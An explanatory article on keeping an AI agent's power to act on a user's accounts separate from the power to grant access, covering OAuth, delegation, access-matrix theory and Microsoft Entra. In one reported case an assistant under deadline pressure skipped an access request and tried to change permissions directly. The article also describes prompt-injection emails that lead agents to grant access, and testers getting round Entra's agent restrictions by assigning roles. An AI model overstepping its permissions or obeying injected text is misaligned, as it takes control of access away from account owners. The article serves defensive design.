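# Owner and delegate permissions for AI agents that act on a user's accounts

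## What is the difference between owning an account and acting on it?

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that carries out tasks by operating other software, such as searching a mailbox, moving a meeting or paying an invoice. To do this for someone, it needs access to that person's accounts. Access involves two easily confused powers, the power to decide who may use the account and the power to use it. Employers separated these powers long before AI when they let secretaries answer their letters, and the web has had standard ways to separate them for more than a decade. Research on how to separate them when the delegate is an AI agent is new, and much of it consists of preprints, draft standards and company documentation.

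Suppose Ana connects her mailbox and calendar to an assistant service, a company that runs AI agents for its customers. Two of its agents work for her. Agent A reads her mail and drafts replies. Agent B sends mail and books meetings.

Ana is the *owner* of the two accounts, which means they belong to her and she decides who may use them. The agents are *delegates*. A delegate is any person or agent allowed to act on someone else's account. Ana has two *connections*, one for each account. A connection is the stored link between an account and the assistant service, together with the credentials that make it work. A *permission* is a record that a named agent may perform a named operation on a named account. Ana has four on file: agent A may read mail and draft mail, and agent B may send mail and book meetings.

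The *power to grant* is the ability to give, widen or restore access to an account. The *power to act* is the ability to use access that somebody has already given. Agent B could send a thousand messages from Ana's mailbox without having any power to grant, but it would have some if it could let a third agent into the mailbox even once. Conversely, an IT administrator may control who can open a colleague's mailbox without ever reading a message in it.

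### Delegation between people

A Gmail user can appoint another person to handle her mail. The delegate can read, send and delete messages in the account, according to Google's *Delegate & collaborate on email*, but cannot change the owner's password or open her Google Account settings. Delegation covers little beyond mail, so the delegate cannot chat in the owner's name or save attachments to her Drive. Messages the delegate sends show the delegate's own address.

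Appointing a delegate takes more steps than acting on the account. The owner must first verify her identity, which Google says is to confirm that the request came from her, and the invitation expires if the other person does not accept it within a week. Google does not explicitly say that a delegate cannot appoint another delegate, but that is a fair inference from the identity check and the settings closed to delegates.

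According to the same page, a delegate can still get into the account after the owner's password expires. Google tells owners who want to prevent this to reset the password or remove the delegate. So the delegate's access depends on an entry in Google's records, which can remain valid even when the owner's password has expired.

In a workplace, the administrator decides whether employees may appoint delegates, and employees may choose only people in the same organisation, according to Google's *Let users delegate access to a Gmail account*. If the administrator switches delegation off, existing appointments stop working but stay on file, and they become active again when someone switches it back on.

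Microsoft offers a similar arrangement in Outlook, for work and school accounts only. The person who gives access picks one of three levels, which Microsoft's *About delegates* lists as Reviewer (can read items), Author (can also create items, and change or delete the ones they created) and Editor (can also change or delete the owner's items). A delegate who tries to do something their level doesn't allow gets an error message. Only the organisation's administrator, not the mailbox's user, can grant "Send as" permission, which lets a delegate send messages under the user's name without any sign of the delegate.

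An owner can give someone else the power to grant access, but she has to do so deliberately. Google's *Choose what others can do with your calendar* describes five levels of sharing for Google Calendar. At the lowest, the other person sees only when the owner is busy. The highest is "Make changes and manage sharing". Someone at the second-highest level can edit events and see who else has access, but cannot give anyone else access. The highest level adds the power to share the calendar with others and to delete it permanently. According to Google's *Share your calendar*, a person who wants to share a calendar that someone else owns must first get that level from the owner.

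### Letting software in without the password

People delegate to software too, and for years they usually did so by handing over their password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists the problems with this. The outside application has to store the password, typically in readable form. It gets far more access than it needs, and the owner cannot limit how long that access lasts or which data it covers. To shut out one application, she has to change the password, which shuts out all the others. If any one application is breached, the attacker gets the password and all the data it protects. A shared password gives the software both of the powers described above, because whoever can log in as the owner can usually do what the owner can do.

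OAuth is the standard that replaced this practice. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, issued version 2.0 in October 2012. Under OAuth the owner approves a request, and the software receives credentials of its own that carry limited access. The standard has four roles:

- The *resource owner* is whoever can grant access to the data. This is Ana.
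- The *client* is the application that makes requests on her behalf. This is the assistant service.
- The *authorization server* checks who Ana is, obtains her decision and issues credentials to the client. Her mail provider runs it.
- The *resource server* holds the data, here her messages, and answers requests that come with a valid credential. Her mail provider runs this as well, though the standard also allows for separate operators.

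The resource owner is defined by the power to grant access, while the client can only act. The client is the assistant service as a whole, not agent A or agent B, so in the basic version of OAuth the mail provider cannot tell which agent is behind a request. Newer kinds of token try to fix this by identifying both the user and the agent.

A single consent, from Ana's click to the first request for her mail, goes like this:

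1. Ana clicks "Connect mailbox" on the assistant service's website. The service sends her browser to the authorization server, along with the service's identifier, the access it wants and a return address.
2. The authorization server confirms that she is Ana, for example by asking her to log in, and asks whether she accepts the request. She types her password on her mail provider's page, so the assistant service never sees it.
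3. If she accepts, the authorization server sends her browser back to the return address with an *authorization code*. The code works only once, and Hardt recommends that it expire within ten minutes.
4. The assistant service sends the code straight to the authorization server and proves its own identity.
5. The authorization server checks the code and the return address, then replies with an access token and, optionally, a refresh token.
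6. The assistant service presents the access token to the resource server and asks for, say, the unread messages. The resource server checks the token and returns them.

Using a code keeps the tokens out of Ana's browser, because they travel directly between the two companies' servers. The browser carries only the code, which is of little use to an outsider who can't also prove they are the assistant service.

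An *access token* is a short-lived credential that the agent's software presents with each request. Ana's access tokens last 60 minutes, the same as the 3,600 seconds in Hardt's sample reply. A *refresh token* lasts longer, 30 days in her case. The service uses it only to get a new access token from the authorization server when the old one expires, and never sends it to the resource server. Ana takes no part in these renewals. Her one click is enough for 720 one-hour access tokens in a row unless someone revokes the access earlier, and revocation may not take effect immediately.

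Each token also has a *scope*, which specifies the operations it allows. The client requests a scope, and the authorization server may issue a narrower one because of its own policy or the owner's instructions, but it must inform the client of the change. The client can also use a refresh token to request access tokens with a narrower scope than the owner approved. The assistant service could use this to give agent B's software a token that allows it to send mail but not read it.

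### Scopes and permissions do not line up

How well can scopes express what Ana wants? Suppose that her mailbox and calendar were Google accounts. Google publishes a list of Gmail scopes for developers, and Google has another for Calendar. Here are Ana's four permissions beside scopes that would cover them:

| Permission on file | Google's description of a matching scope |
|---|---|
| Agent A may read mail | "View your email messages and settings" |
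| Agent A may draft mail | "Manage drafts and send emails" |
| Agent B may send mail | "Send email on your behalf" |
| Agent B may book meetings | "View and edit events on all your calendars" |

The second row is a problem because Ana wants agent A to draft messages but never send them, and every Gmail scope that covers drafts also covers sending. Agent A's token therefore lets it send a message to anyone. The permission record at the assistant service stops agent A from sending, but only if the service checks the record before letting each request through. If the check fails, or the developers forgot to write it, the mail provider will accept the message because the token is valid and the scope allows it. Ana could not see this risk from the consent screen, where she approved drafts and sending together.

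Scopes also determine whether an application can grant access to others. In Gmail, the scope that covers "who can manage your mail" is open only to administrators of organisations, through a special account with authority over the whole organisation. Such an administrator can add a delegate to a colleague's mailbox without any verification email going out, according to Google's *Manage delegates*. An ordinary application like Ana's assistant service cannot get this scope. Calendar is less restrictive. Its broadest scope lets the holder "see, edit, share, and permanently delete" every calendar the user can access, and a separate scope covers seeing and changing the sharing permissions of calendars the user owns. Agent B needs neither to book meetings, but a developer in a hurry might ask for the broadest scope. If Ana clicked "allow", she would hand over the power to grant access along with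 the power to act. Google advises developers to choose the narrowest scope that will do, but Ana bears the risk if they ignore that advice.

### What changes when the delegate is an AI agent

South, Marro and colleagues (2025) argue in a preprint, *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, that users could authorize an agent through the same flow they already use to approve a calendar application's request for their data. Because agents can act by themselves, they also want other parties to be able to verify that they are dealing with an AI agent, that it acts for a specific person, and that it has permission for what it is doing. In their example, a user buying a flight could paste her card number into the agent's instructions and tell it to stick to a budget, but she would then be relying entirely on the model to behave well. They would rather have the booking service store the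 card and enforce a spending limit.

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a March draft at the IETF, also builds on existing standards, including OAuth. It requires a user to delegate authority to any agent that acts on her behalf. An IETF working group adopted the draft, and a successor had replaced it by September. The details may still change.

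The consent flow may carry over, but an agent is given a goal and works out the steps as it goes, whereas a conventional calendar application does what its programmers wrote. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in the survey preprint *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, treat this as the root of the difficulty, because the plan is often incomplete when the owner consents. If Ana tells agent B to sort out a clash on Thursday, it might move one meeting, cancel the other, or write to six people to ask what suits them. Its permissions allow all of these, though Ana may have had only the first in mind.

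The owner may also be asleep when the agent acts. Refresh tokens exist so that software can keep working without her, and an agent's work includes making decisions. South's *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper on agents and access, includes "Asynchronous Execution and Durable Delegated Authority" among its example use cases, meaning that an agent keeps working, with lasting permission, while the owner is elsewhere.

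An agent's work and its permission to do that work can end at different times. Agent B may finish arranging Ana's conference trip on day nine, while the refresh token stays valid for another 21 days. Work can also continue after the approval ends. Zhou and Zhang describe a message that stays in a queue after somebody has withdrawn approval for it, and a helper agent that continues after the agent that engaged it has changed its plan.

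Zhou and Zhang distinguish four terms that people often use interchangeably. *Authority* is all the resources someone may access and all the effects she may produce. A *permission* is a single allowed operation. A *grant* passes part of the user's authority to an agent for a task, under stated conditions. An *approval* is an explicit yes, from the user or a reviewer she has named, that allows a sensitive operation to proceed or expands the grant.

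Ana's authority over her mailbox covers everything she can do there. "Agent B may send mail" is a permission. "Arrange my trip to the conference, write only to the organisers and the hotel, and finish by Friday" is a grant. When agent B asks whether it may also write to her sister about a spare room, and Ana says yes, that is an approval, and since it widens the grant it takes the power to grant to give it. (OAuth has its own use of one of these words: its "authorization grant" is a credential, such as the code in step 3 above, and says nothing about trips or Fridays.)

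The distinction matters most when an instruction comes from someone with no authority over the account. Agent A reads Ana's mail, and any stranger can email her. Suppose a message asks her assistant to share her calendar with the sender. Zhou and Zhang argue that what an agent reads may inform its decisions without giving anyone authority. The sender has no authority over Ana's calendar, so the message cannot authorize the agent to share it, however official it looks. The agent may still follow the request, and if it also has the power to share the calendar, only its own judgement prevents it from doing so.

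## Why should an agent that can act be unable to grant access?

Suppose the assistant service let agent A add other agents to Ana's accounts, to save her clicking. On Monday, agent A adds agent C and gives it permission to read her mail. On Wednesday, Ana notices that agent A is drafting strange replies and removes it. Agent C keeps reading her mail because its permission is a separate record, and Ana may not know that agent C exists. If agent C can add agents too, it can let agent A back in on Thursday.

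Removing an agent is Ana's main remedy when something goes wrong, and here it fails. (Some systems also delete whatever a removed agent granted, but only if they recorded who let whom in.)

The power to grant access also makes the worst case worse. Without it, agent A can do only what its permissions allow, provided the assistant service enforces them. It could read every message Ana has ever received, and removing it afterwards wouldn't undo that, but it couldn't send mail or touch her calendar. With the power to grant access, it could use or hand out any permission Ana could give, however carefully she chose its original two. It could give itself permission to send mail, open her calendar to a stranger, and grant permissions to any number of other agents.

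Granting an outsider access to a mailbox exposes more than leaking a single message does, because the outsider can keep reading new messages until somebody finds the permission and removes it.

### What access-control theory adds

Computer scientists studied a formal version of this problem fifty years ago. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, describe a computer system's permissions as a table, the access matrix. Each row is a subject (someone or something that can act), each column is an object, and each cell lists the rights that the subject has over the object. Ana's arrangement would look like this:

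| | Mailbox | Calendar |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | own | own |
| Agent A | read, draft | |
| Agent B | send | book |

The matrix changes only through a fixed set of commands. A command first checks whether certain rights are present and, if they are, carries out simple operations such as entering a right in a cell or deleting one. In Harrison and colleagues' simplest example, the owner of a file can confer any right to it except ownership, and can take those rights away. The command for conferring a right checks that whoever runs it has "own" for that file, so Agent A would fail the check.

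A command *leaks* a right if it enters that right in a cell that did not contain it. A starting matrix is *safe* for a right if no sequence of commands ends in a leak. Almost every useful system would be unsafe by this definition, because owners can grant rights. Harrison and colleagues therefore suggest testing for safety only after deleting the rows of the owner and anyone else she trusts not to pass on the right. For Ana, the test becomes whether the agents could spread access among themselves if she did nothing.

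Their main result is that whether a right can leak is undecidable in general, which means that no algorithm can give the correct answer for every system and every starting matrix. The proof uses the Turing machine, a simplified model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. No algorithm can tell, for every such machine, whether it will ever reach its final state. Harrison and colleagues show how to build, for any Turing machine, a permission system that imitates it. Each cell of the tape becomes a subject, the symbol in the cell becomes a right, and each move becomes a command that deletes some rights and enters others. One particular right leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state. An algorithm that could detect every possible leak could therefore also tell whether any Turing machine reaches its final state, which is impossible.

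Some systems can still be analysed despite this result. According to a textbook chapter, *Foundational Results*, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a system in the same year for which an algorithm can decide whether a right can leak in time proportional to the system's size. Tripunitara and Li later corrected two errors in the 1976 paper in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, but the undecidability result still holds. They also proved undecidability for the question Ana cares about most, whether a right to one particular object can leak.

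If agents can act but not grant access, it is trivial to determine whether a right can leak. A leak requires a command that enters a right in the access matrix. If no agent can run such a command, no number of steps will add a right, and an engineer can check this by reading the list of commands. Tripunitara and Li give an example that is almost as easy. The only command that grants the right to read a file requires the person running it to have that right already, and nobody starts with it, so nobody can ever get it.

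This argument is especially useful for AI because it holds whatever the agents want and however clever they are. But it requires a complete list of commands, which is hard to guarantee when an agent can read a mailbox. Rishi Bhargava, co-founder of the identity security company Descope, points out in Tom's Guide's *3 accounts you should think twice about letting an AI agent access* that many services send password resets by email. His company sells products for this kind of problem, but the mechanism is well known. An agent that can read Ana's mail and open web pages might be able to reset her password at a shop or a bank. Permission to read mail may therefore also give an agent the power to grant access at other services.

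Recovery addresses carry the same risk. Stack Overflow's *AI agents expose the security checks you never actually wrote* (2026) discusses an attacker who used a conversation with an agent to add a recovery email address to an account. It recommends a line of ordinary code that checks whether the logged-in person owns the account. The login information comes from outside the conversation, so the attacker can't change the result of the check by persuading the agent.

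### The confused deputy

An agent with no bad intentions can still misuse the power to grant access. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, which translated customers' source code into runnable programs, also collected usage statistics, so the operators let it write files in the system directory that held the statistics file. The same directory held the company's billing records. Customers could choose where the compiler put its debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The customer didn't have permission to write there, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records.

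According to Hardy, the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and the operators, and no way to specify which it was using for a given file. The obvious repairs didn't work well. Barring the compiler from writing customers' output to the system directory would have blocked customers who might have had good reason to put files there. Protecting the billing file by name would have left other sensitive files exposed. Hardy writes that each new restriction broke legitimate programs and each new exception opened a security hole. By his last count, the rule for opening a file contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

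He preferred *capabilities*, each of which identifies one thing and carries the authority to use it. The operators would give the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and the customer would supply another for the debugging output. A customer without a capability for the billing file could not direct the debugging output there.

*Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a blog post by the security company Semgrep, applies Hardy's story to AI agents. Agent A is in a worse position than the compiler, because the customer gave the compiler only a file name, while agent A receives whole emails, including ones like the stranger's request for Ana's calendar. Security researchers call this kind of attack *prompt injection*. The language model processes both Ana's instructions and the stranger's message as text, and it can mistake one for the other. Filtering out every email that asks for access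 would run into Hardy's problem, because Ana's colleagues sometimes have good reason to ask for her calendar.

A malicious email can trick an agent into misusing its access, for example by putting private information in a draft, even if the agent can't grant access to others. If the agent can also grant access, the sender needs to trick it only once, into giving access to another agent that the sender controls. From then on, the sender can read the user's mail through that second agent.

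The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) proposes ten tenets for managing agent identity in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the tenets separate what an agent is allowed to do from what it decides to try, and preventing a confused deputy requires several of them together. One tenet requires access decisions to be deterministic, so the same request always gets the same answer under the same rules. NIST concedes that current technology doesn't fully meet every tenet.

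### A helpful agent and an incomplete block

An agent may also try to grant access when nobody has attacked it. Vivek Vuppala, who builds AI products for companies, describes one case in Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*. His team was testing an assistant that could file requests for access to company systems. A tester mentioned that the owner of a dashboard was out and that the deadline was the next day. Within seconds, the assistant skipped the request and tried to change the permissions directly. This is a single anecdote, and Vuppala doesn't name the model or say how often this happened or whether the attempt succeeded. But an agent trained to finish tasks could plausibly treat a missing permission as an obstacle to get around.

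Microsoft has built part of the separation into Entra, its service for managing an organisation's accounts and permissions. Microsoft says many powerful functions in Entra were designed for a careful human administrator, so it bars agents from roles such as Global Administrator and User Administrator, and from some permissions that would let them manage other people's accounts or roles. Human administrators cannot override these blocks. An agent can still get permission to read one user's mail if that user or an administrator consents.

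Many roles are still open to agents, however, and some involve granting access to others. One is Exchange Administrator, which manages an organisation's mail system. Another is Customer LockBox Access Approver, which exists solely to decide whether to approve requests from Microsoft staff to see the organisation's data.

Compass Security, a security firm, tested the blocks and published its results in June 2026. It tried to give agents 1,041 permissions, and Entra blocked 97 of them. Many of the other 944 may be harmless, but the firm classed six as dangerous. In some cases Microsoft had blocked one permission and left open another with much the same effect. In one demonstration, an agent could not hold the most powerful role, Global Administrator, but it had permission to assign roles, and the testers used that permission to make an ordinary user a Global Administrator.

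Compass Security also found that the parent account of a group of agents can always create more agents, even without an administrator's visible approval. The new agents can inherit permissions from the parent that don't appear in their own records. Agent C could be created this way. Microsoft says the lists will change, so some of these gaps may already have closed. But a list of forbidden permissions is a weak defence unless someone checks whether each permission left off it would let its holder change who has access.

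### When the agent uses Ana's own browser

An agent with all of Ana's rights could let other people into her accounts, because she can. Ayende, in *AI Agents Security*, sees no need for the separation and argues that for security purposes an agent acting on behalf of a user is that user, with the same rights. If someone talks the agent into looking up a neighbour's orders, the lookup should fail as it would for the user. That rule protects the neighbour, but it doesn't stop someone from talking the agent into sharing Ana's accounts. AWS's *Agent identity and permission management* also recommends limiting an agent to what its user may do, but it recommends keeping the agent's permissions separate from the human's.

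An agent that works in a browser where Ana is logged in clicks buttons on web pages instead of presenting a token of its own. South notes that such agents bypass the controls built around tokens, and that websites can hardly tell their clicks from the user's. Suppose Ana asks one to tidy up next week's meetings, and it finds an online scheduling tool that requests access to her calendar. The tool sends the browser to the calendar provider's consent screen. Ana is already logged in, so the only step left may be to click "Allow". If the agent clicks it, the provider issues tokens to a company Ana has never heard of and records that she consented.

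In this case, the agent can both act on the account and grant access to it, and the four permissions on file at the assistant service can't stop it from granting access. How often agents would do this without being told to is an open question.

*Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026), an earlier NIST post, discusses agents that run on a user's computer under the user's own account. According to @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, NIST warns that these agents can impersonate the user across a wide range of actions, and suggests confining them to a sandbox, an environment that limits what they can reach. Ana could do something similar by giving the agent a separate browser in which she isn't logged in to anything important. That works for comparing hotels, but not for tasks that require access to her calendar.

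The other defence is to make granting access harder than acting. A provider can ask Ana to prove her identity again before it shows the consent screen or changes who can use the account. The agent must not be able to supply the proof itself, which rules out a password if the browser fills it in automatically and an emailed code if agent A reads her mail. Vuppala, in Biometric Update, suggests a passkey that the user confirms with a tap, or a biometric check that tests for a live person.

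Asking for approval on a separate device adds further protection. South recommends a standard called Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication for connections to services the user hasn't dealt with before. The agent pauses, Ana gets a request on her phone, and the agent continues only if she approves. This works as long as the agent doesn't also control the phone.

Ana also needs to know what she is approving. If the agent writes the approval request on her phone, it can describe access to her whole mailbox as "finish setting up your trip". The provider should write the request, based on the access it is about to give. Her approval should cover only that access, or the agent might add a second change right after she confirms the first.

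### Does the owner become a bottleneck?

Separating permission to act from permission to grant access can delay work. If agent B needs new access at three in the morning, it has to wait until Ana wakes up. In Vuppala's test, the dashboard owner was away, and an assistant that obeyed the rules might have missed the deadline.

But most of an agent's work needs no new access, and Ana can decide on predictable exceptions in advance. South proposes that users or administrators write policies for software to enforce, with requests for approval only when an action looks unusual. Ana might allow any agent she has already approved to see when she is busy, but not what her meetings are about. She has then granted that access herself, and the agent still cannot grant any. An organisation can also name a second person to approve requests when the first is away. Fewer requests also improve security, because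 people who get too many start approving them without reading.

South would also let users state what they want in plain language and have AI help translate it into exact permissions. This is convenient, but it can reintroduce the original problem. If Ana approves "book my travel" and a model translates that into permission to read all her mail, the model has in effect granted that access. She should see the resulting permissions before they take effect, at least when they go beyond what her agents already have.

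### Can an agent bring in helpers?

The objection about helpers is harder to answer. A capable agent may split a large task among several specialised agents, and South treats this as basic to how agents will work. If Ana had to approve each helper, the arrangement could become useless.

Many helpers don't need access. Agent B can give a flight-finding agent the dates and destination without giving it access to the calendar. When a helper does need access, the usual proposal is narrowing, which lets an agent pass on only part of its own authority.

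Narrowing prevents agent B from granting a permission it doesn't have, but it doesn't preserve the division Ana made between her agents. Agent A may read her mail and agent B may send it. If each may pass on its permissions, agent A can give agent B permission to read, and agent B can then read her private messages and send them anywhere. In terms of the access matrix, the agents can't create a right that none of them holds, but any of them could end up with all the rights they collectively hold.

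So Ana has to decide whether an agent may bring in helpers, which ones, and for which operations. She might let agent B share her free times with any scheduling agent for a day, and rule out passing on access to her mailbox altogether. For anything beyond that, the agent can propose a grant that only she can make. Vuppala's design for company systems would work like this for her:

1. Agent B proposes that agent C read her calendar until Friday. The assistant service stores the proposal, and agent C still has no access.
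2. The service sends the details to Ana's phone, taking them from the stored proposal and not from agent B's description of it.
3. Ana approves with her passkey.
4. A separate program, whose credentials agent B never sees, checks that the proposal is still valid and writes the permission.

If agent B itself tries to write the permission, the service rejects the attempt, whether a deadline, a malicious email or the agent's own reasoning prompted it.

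Developers can test this before customers depend on it. Vuppala recommends making the same request three times, each after the same successful login. The first request goes through the normal approval process and should result in working access. In the second, the tester presses the agent to grant access directly, and the user's permissions should not change. In the third, the connection fails after the system has saved the request, and the agent's retry should not create a second one.

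## Who should hold which power over an account?

The power to grant and the power to act each include several smaller powers, which Ana can give to different parties. For example, she may want the assistant service to suspend agent B at the first sign of trouble but to ask her before switching it back on.

Eleven powers cover most of what anyone can do with an agent's access. The first four are *connecting* an account, *granting* a permission, *acting* on it and *approving a single action*, such as one message or one booking. *Widening* a permission makes it cover more, and *narrowing* it makes it cover less. *Reading the log* shows what the agents have done. *Pausing* an agent suspends its power to act but keeps its permissions on record, and *resuming* it lifts the pause. *Revoking* ends a permission or makes a credential invalid early. *Disconnecting* removes the whole connection, including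 its credentials and every permission that depends on it.

The table divides these powers among four parties. Ana has no administrator at home, and her service provider is the assistant service.

| Power | Owner | Agent | Administrator, in a firm | Service provider | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect | Yes | No | Yes | No | Every later permission depends on it |
| Grant | Yes | May propose | Yes | No | A wrong grant can expose data for good |
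| Widen | Yes | May propose | Yes | No | Same risk as a new grant |
| Narrow | Yes | Its own permissions | Yes | Yes | The owner can reverse a mistake |
| Act | Yes | Within its permissions | No | No | Controlling access doesn't require using it |
| Approve a single action | Yes, or a reviewer she names | No | If named as reviewer | No | An agent can't be a check on itself |
| Read the log | Yes | Its own entries, without editing them | Yes | As far as running the service requires | Logs reveal who wrote to whom |
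| Pause | Yes | Itself | Yes | Yes | Speed matters more than certainty |
| Resume | Yes | No | Yes | No | Someone should find out what went wrong first |
| Revoke | Yes | Its own permissions | Yes | Yes | Only the owner or administrator can grant it again |
| Disconnect | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, with notice | Cuts off every agent that uses the account |

Suppose Ana connects her mailbox and calendar on Monday and grants the four permissions. On Tuesday agent B tries to send an invitation to forty people, and the service asks her first because the list is long. She approves it, but the next long list will need separate approval. On Wednesday agent A finishes clearing the backlog and gives up its permission to draft mail. On Thursday the service detects agent B sending the same message every few seconds and pauses it. Ana reads the log, has the fault fixed and resumes the agent. On Friday she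 revokes agent B's permission to send mail, but it continues to book meetings.

The log lets her make Thursday's decision. *Delegation Rights (2026)*, a preprint on agents that act inside people's online accounts, argues that users should be able to see what the agent did, when, under what authorization, and whether any step needed extra confirmation. It also argues that users should be able to end an agent's authority without closing the account.

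### Stopping takes less trust than starting

The table follows the rule that many parties can hold the powers that reduce access, but few should hold the powers that enlarge or restore it. If the service pauses agent B by mistake, some meetings go unbooked until Ana resumes it. But if it mistakenly lets a stranger's agent into her mailbox, the stranger may copy ten years of messages before she notices, and correcting the mistake won't undo that.

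Harrison and colleagues' access matrix model, which represents permissions as a table of rights, gives this rule some formal support. Commands in the model can check that rights are present, but not that they are absent. Deleting a right therefore can't make a new command possible, so a party that can only delete rights can't cause a leak, even if it is foolish or hostile. Real systems can behave differently. If a firm's software promotes a manager whenever the person in charge of an agent leaves, removing that person gives the manager new powers.

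The same rule explains why an agent may give up its own permissions but not take them back. If a malicious email persuades agent A to give up its permission to read mail, Ana loses only an afternoon's drafts. If agent A could also restore that permission, another malicious email could persuade it to do so, and giving up the permission would protect nobody. Disconnecting the mailbox is different because it affects other agents. If agent A did it, agent B couldn't send mail either.

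*Intelligent AI Delegation (2026)*, another preprint, proposes "meta-permissions", which govern what an agent may grant to the agents it delegates to, because an agent may be good at a task without knowing enough to judge whether other agents are capable or trustworthy. It also suggests that an agent could earn standing permissions for routine, reversible work through a reputation score, and would keep them only while it stayed trustworthy. Suspending access when the score falls fits the rule above, but restoring it when the score recovers would be riskier, because an agent could then regain access by doing whatever raises the score.

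Access can also grow through a series of reasonable requests. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. Its July 2026 version covers "step-up authorization", in which an application asks for more access partway through a task. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) says the application should preserve the scopes it requested earlier when it does this. That keeps a long task from breaking halfway, but stepping up never drops access the agent has stopped needing, so someone with the power to narrow access has to remove it.

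### Microsoft's owners, sponsors and managers

Microsoft has built much of this division into Entra, which assigns three kinds of people to an agent. Its use of "owner" is confusing, because an Entra owner is a technical administrator of the agent, typically a developer or someone in IT. If agent B ran in Entra, its owner would manage its settings and credentials, while the mailbox it sends from would still belong to somebody else.

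A *sponsor* answers for the agent's business purpose and decides whether the organisation still needs it. A *manager* is responsible for the agent in the organisation's hierarchy. Every agent must have a sponsor when someone creates it, but owners and managers are optional. Microsoft's documentation, with the September correction described below, divides the powers like this:

| Power over the agent | Owner | Sponsor | Manager |
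|---|---|---|---|
| Change settings and credentials | Yes | No | No |
| Add owners | Yes | No | No |
| Add sponsors | Yes | Yes | No |
| Disable | Yes | Yes | No |
| Re-enable | Yes | No | No |
| Delete, with the option of restoring | Yes | Yes | No |
| Restore after deletion | Yes | No | No |
| Delete permanently | Yes | No | No |

Sponsors and managers can also request access for an agent, which matches "may propose" in Ana's table. Microsoft's deployment guidance requires sponsors because if nobody is assigned to an agent, no human is accountable when it collects too many permissions or needs to be suspended.

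Until early September 2026, Microsoft's documentation listed "enabling and disabling agent identities" among a sponsor's powers. Microsoft then removed "enabling", according to EntraDiff's *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers*, a page on a site that tracks such changes. Under the new text, sponsors who disable or delete an agent by mistake should ask an owner or administrator to recover it. EntraDiff's *Manage Agent Identities End User* (2026) shows the same change in the guide for ordinary users. According to that guide, disabling an agent blocks users from reaching it and prevents it from getting tokens.

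This is the asymmetry in a commercial product, though Microsoft may have corrected an error in its documentation without changing the product. The older page contradicted itself, because its passage on owners already said that they could re-enable an agent "unlike sponsors". Independent tests don't resolve this either. Compass Security ran about 460 tests of who could change what and found that sponsors had no technical control beyond adding more sponsors, but its list of tested actions doesn't include disabling or re-enabling an agent.

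Entra creates agents from a *blueprint*, a template that also holds their credentials. Compass Security found that a blueprint's owners could perform every action it tested on the blueprint, including adding credentials. Anyone who holds those credentials can log in as the agents made from the blueprint. An Entra owner may therefore be able to act with an agent's access as well as manage it, so firms should choose owners as carefully as they choose administrators.

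Microsoft also allows software to be an owner, so that a management program can modify or delete agents without a person stepping in. But a program that owns an agent can also re-enable it, so an organisation that wants a human to decide whether to re-enable an agent has to keep software off the list of owners.

### When the owner is a firm

Ana's mailbox at work belongs to her employer. The firm is the owner, its administrators use the power to grant on its behalf, and Ana is a delegate, much like her agents at home. (Who has the legal right to authorise an agent is a separate matter.)

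Until recently, connecting an AI application to a work account often took two decisions. With Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, an administrator enabled a connector to an outside service and then each employee authorized it, according to Anthropic's *Centrally manage authorization for MCP connectors*. An MCP extension called Enterprise-Managed Authorization, stable since June 2026, removes the employee's step. It relies on the firm's *identity provider*, the system that employees log in to for all their work applications. In MCP's terms, each outside service offers its data or tools through a *server*. For Ana it would work like this:

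1. An administrator approves a server, say one for the firm's project tracker, and chooses which groups of employees may use it.
2. Ana logs in to the AI application with her work login.
3. The application asks the identity provider for a signed statement that vouches for Ana to the project tracker. The identity provider checks the administrator's policy and issues the statement or refuses.
4. The application sends the statement to the project tracker's authorization server, which verifies it and returns an access token.

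Ana never sees a consent screen. The outside service still keeps some control, because it can check the statement and then issue its own limited tokens, as Atlassian does in its version.

Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* notes that new employees ordinarily may have to authorize dozens of services by hand, and that the firm has to revoke access at each service separately when someone leaves. The extension benefits the firm by letting it manage both tasks in one place. It also stops employees from accidentally linking a personal account to a work tool, because they no longer choose the account.

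The extension also lets administrators see more. Aaron Parecki, who directs identity standards at Okta, the first identity provider to support it, told SC Media that administrators otherwise have a "massive blind spot". Their logs show an employee signing in, but not the application later giving a token to an agent, so the firm owns the accounts without knowing who can use them. Okta sells the remedy, but the gap results from how OAuth works, because the token passes between two other companies.

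Suppose an administrator approves a connector to the document store for a whole department, including Ana, who handles staff complaints. Ana never sees a consent screen, so she can't review the requested scopes, choose when to connect, or refuse. She might have refused because her folders contain colleagues' medical details, a fact the administrator may not know. According to SC Media, an agent that needs more access later can request it without prompting the user.

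That last feature could improve security. SC Media reports that under ordinary OAuth, most organisations grant broad access at the start because asking again is disruptive. If asking again is easy, an agent can start with a short-lived, read-only token. But it can then keep requesting more access until it reaches the limit of the administrator's policy, so a generous policy effectively grants every agent broad access in advance.

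Employees' consent may have been a weak safeguard anyway if they faced many consent screens in a row. MCP's documentation calls the user-driven model "ideal" for consumers, because it lets them control what reaches their data, and recommends the central model for firms. As a middle course, the administrator could keep the power to grant access while each employee kept the power to pause a connector on their own account. Ana could then protect her complaints folder without giving anyone new access.

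*Enterprise Managed Auth for connectors* describes Anthropic's version of this arrangement as a beta, and the signed statement relies on a specification that is still an IETF draft. The outside service decides how long its access tokens last, so the policy set by the firm's administrator can limit what access an agent gets but not how long it keeps that access.

### Accounts with two owners

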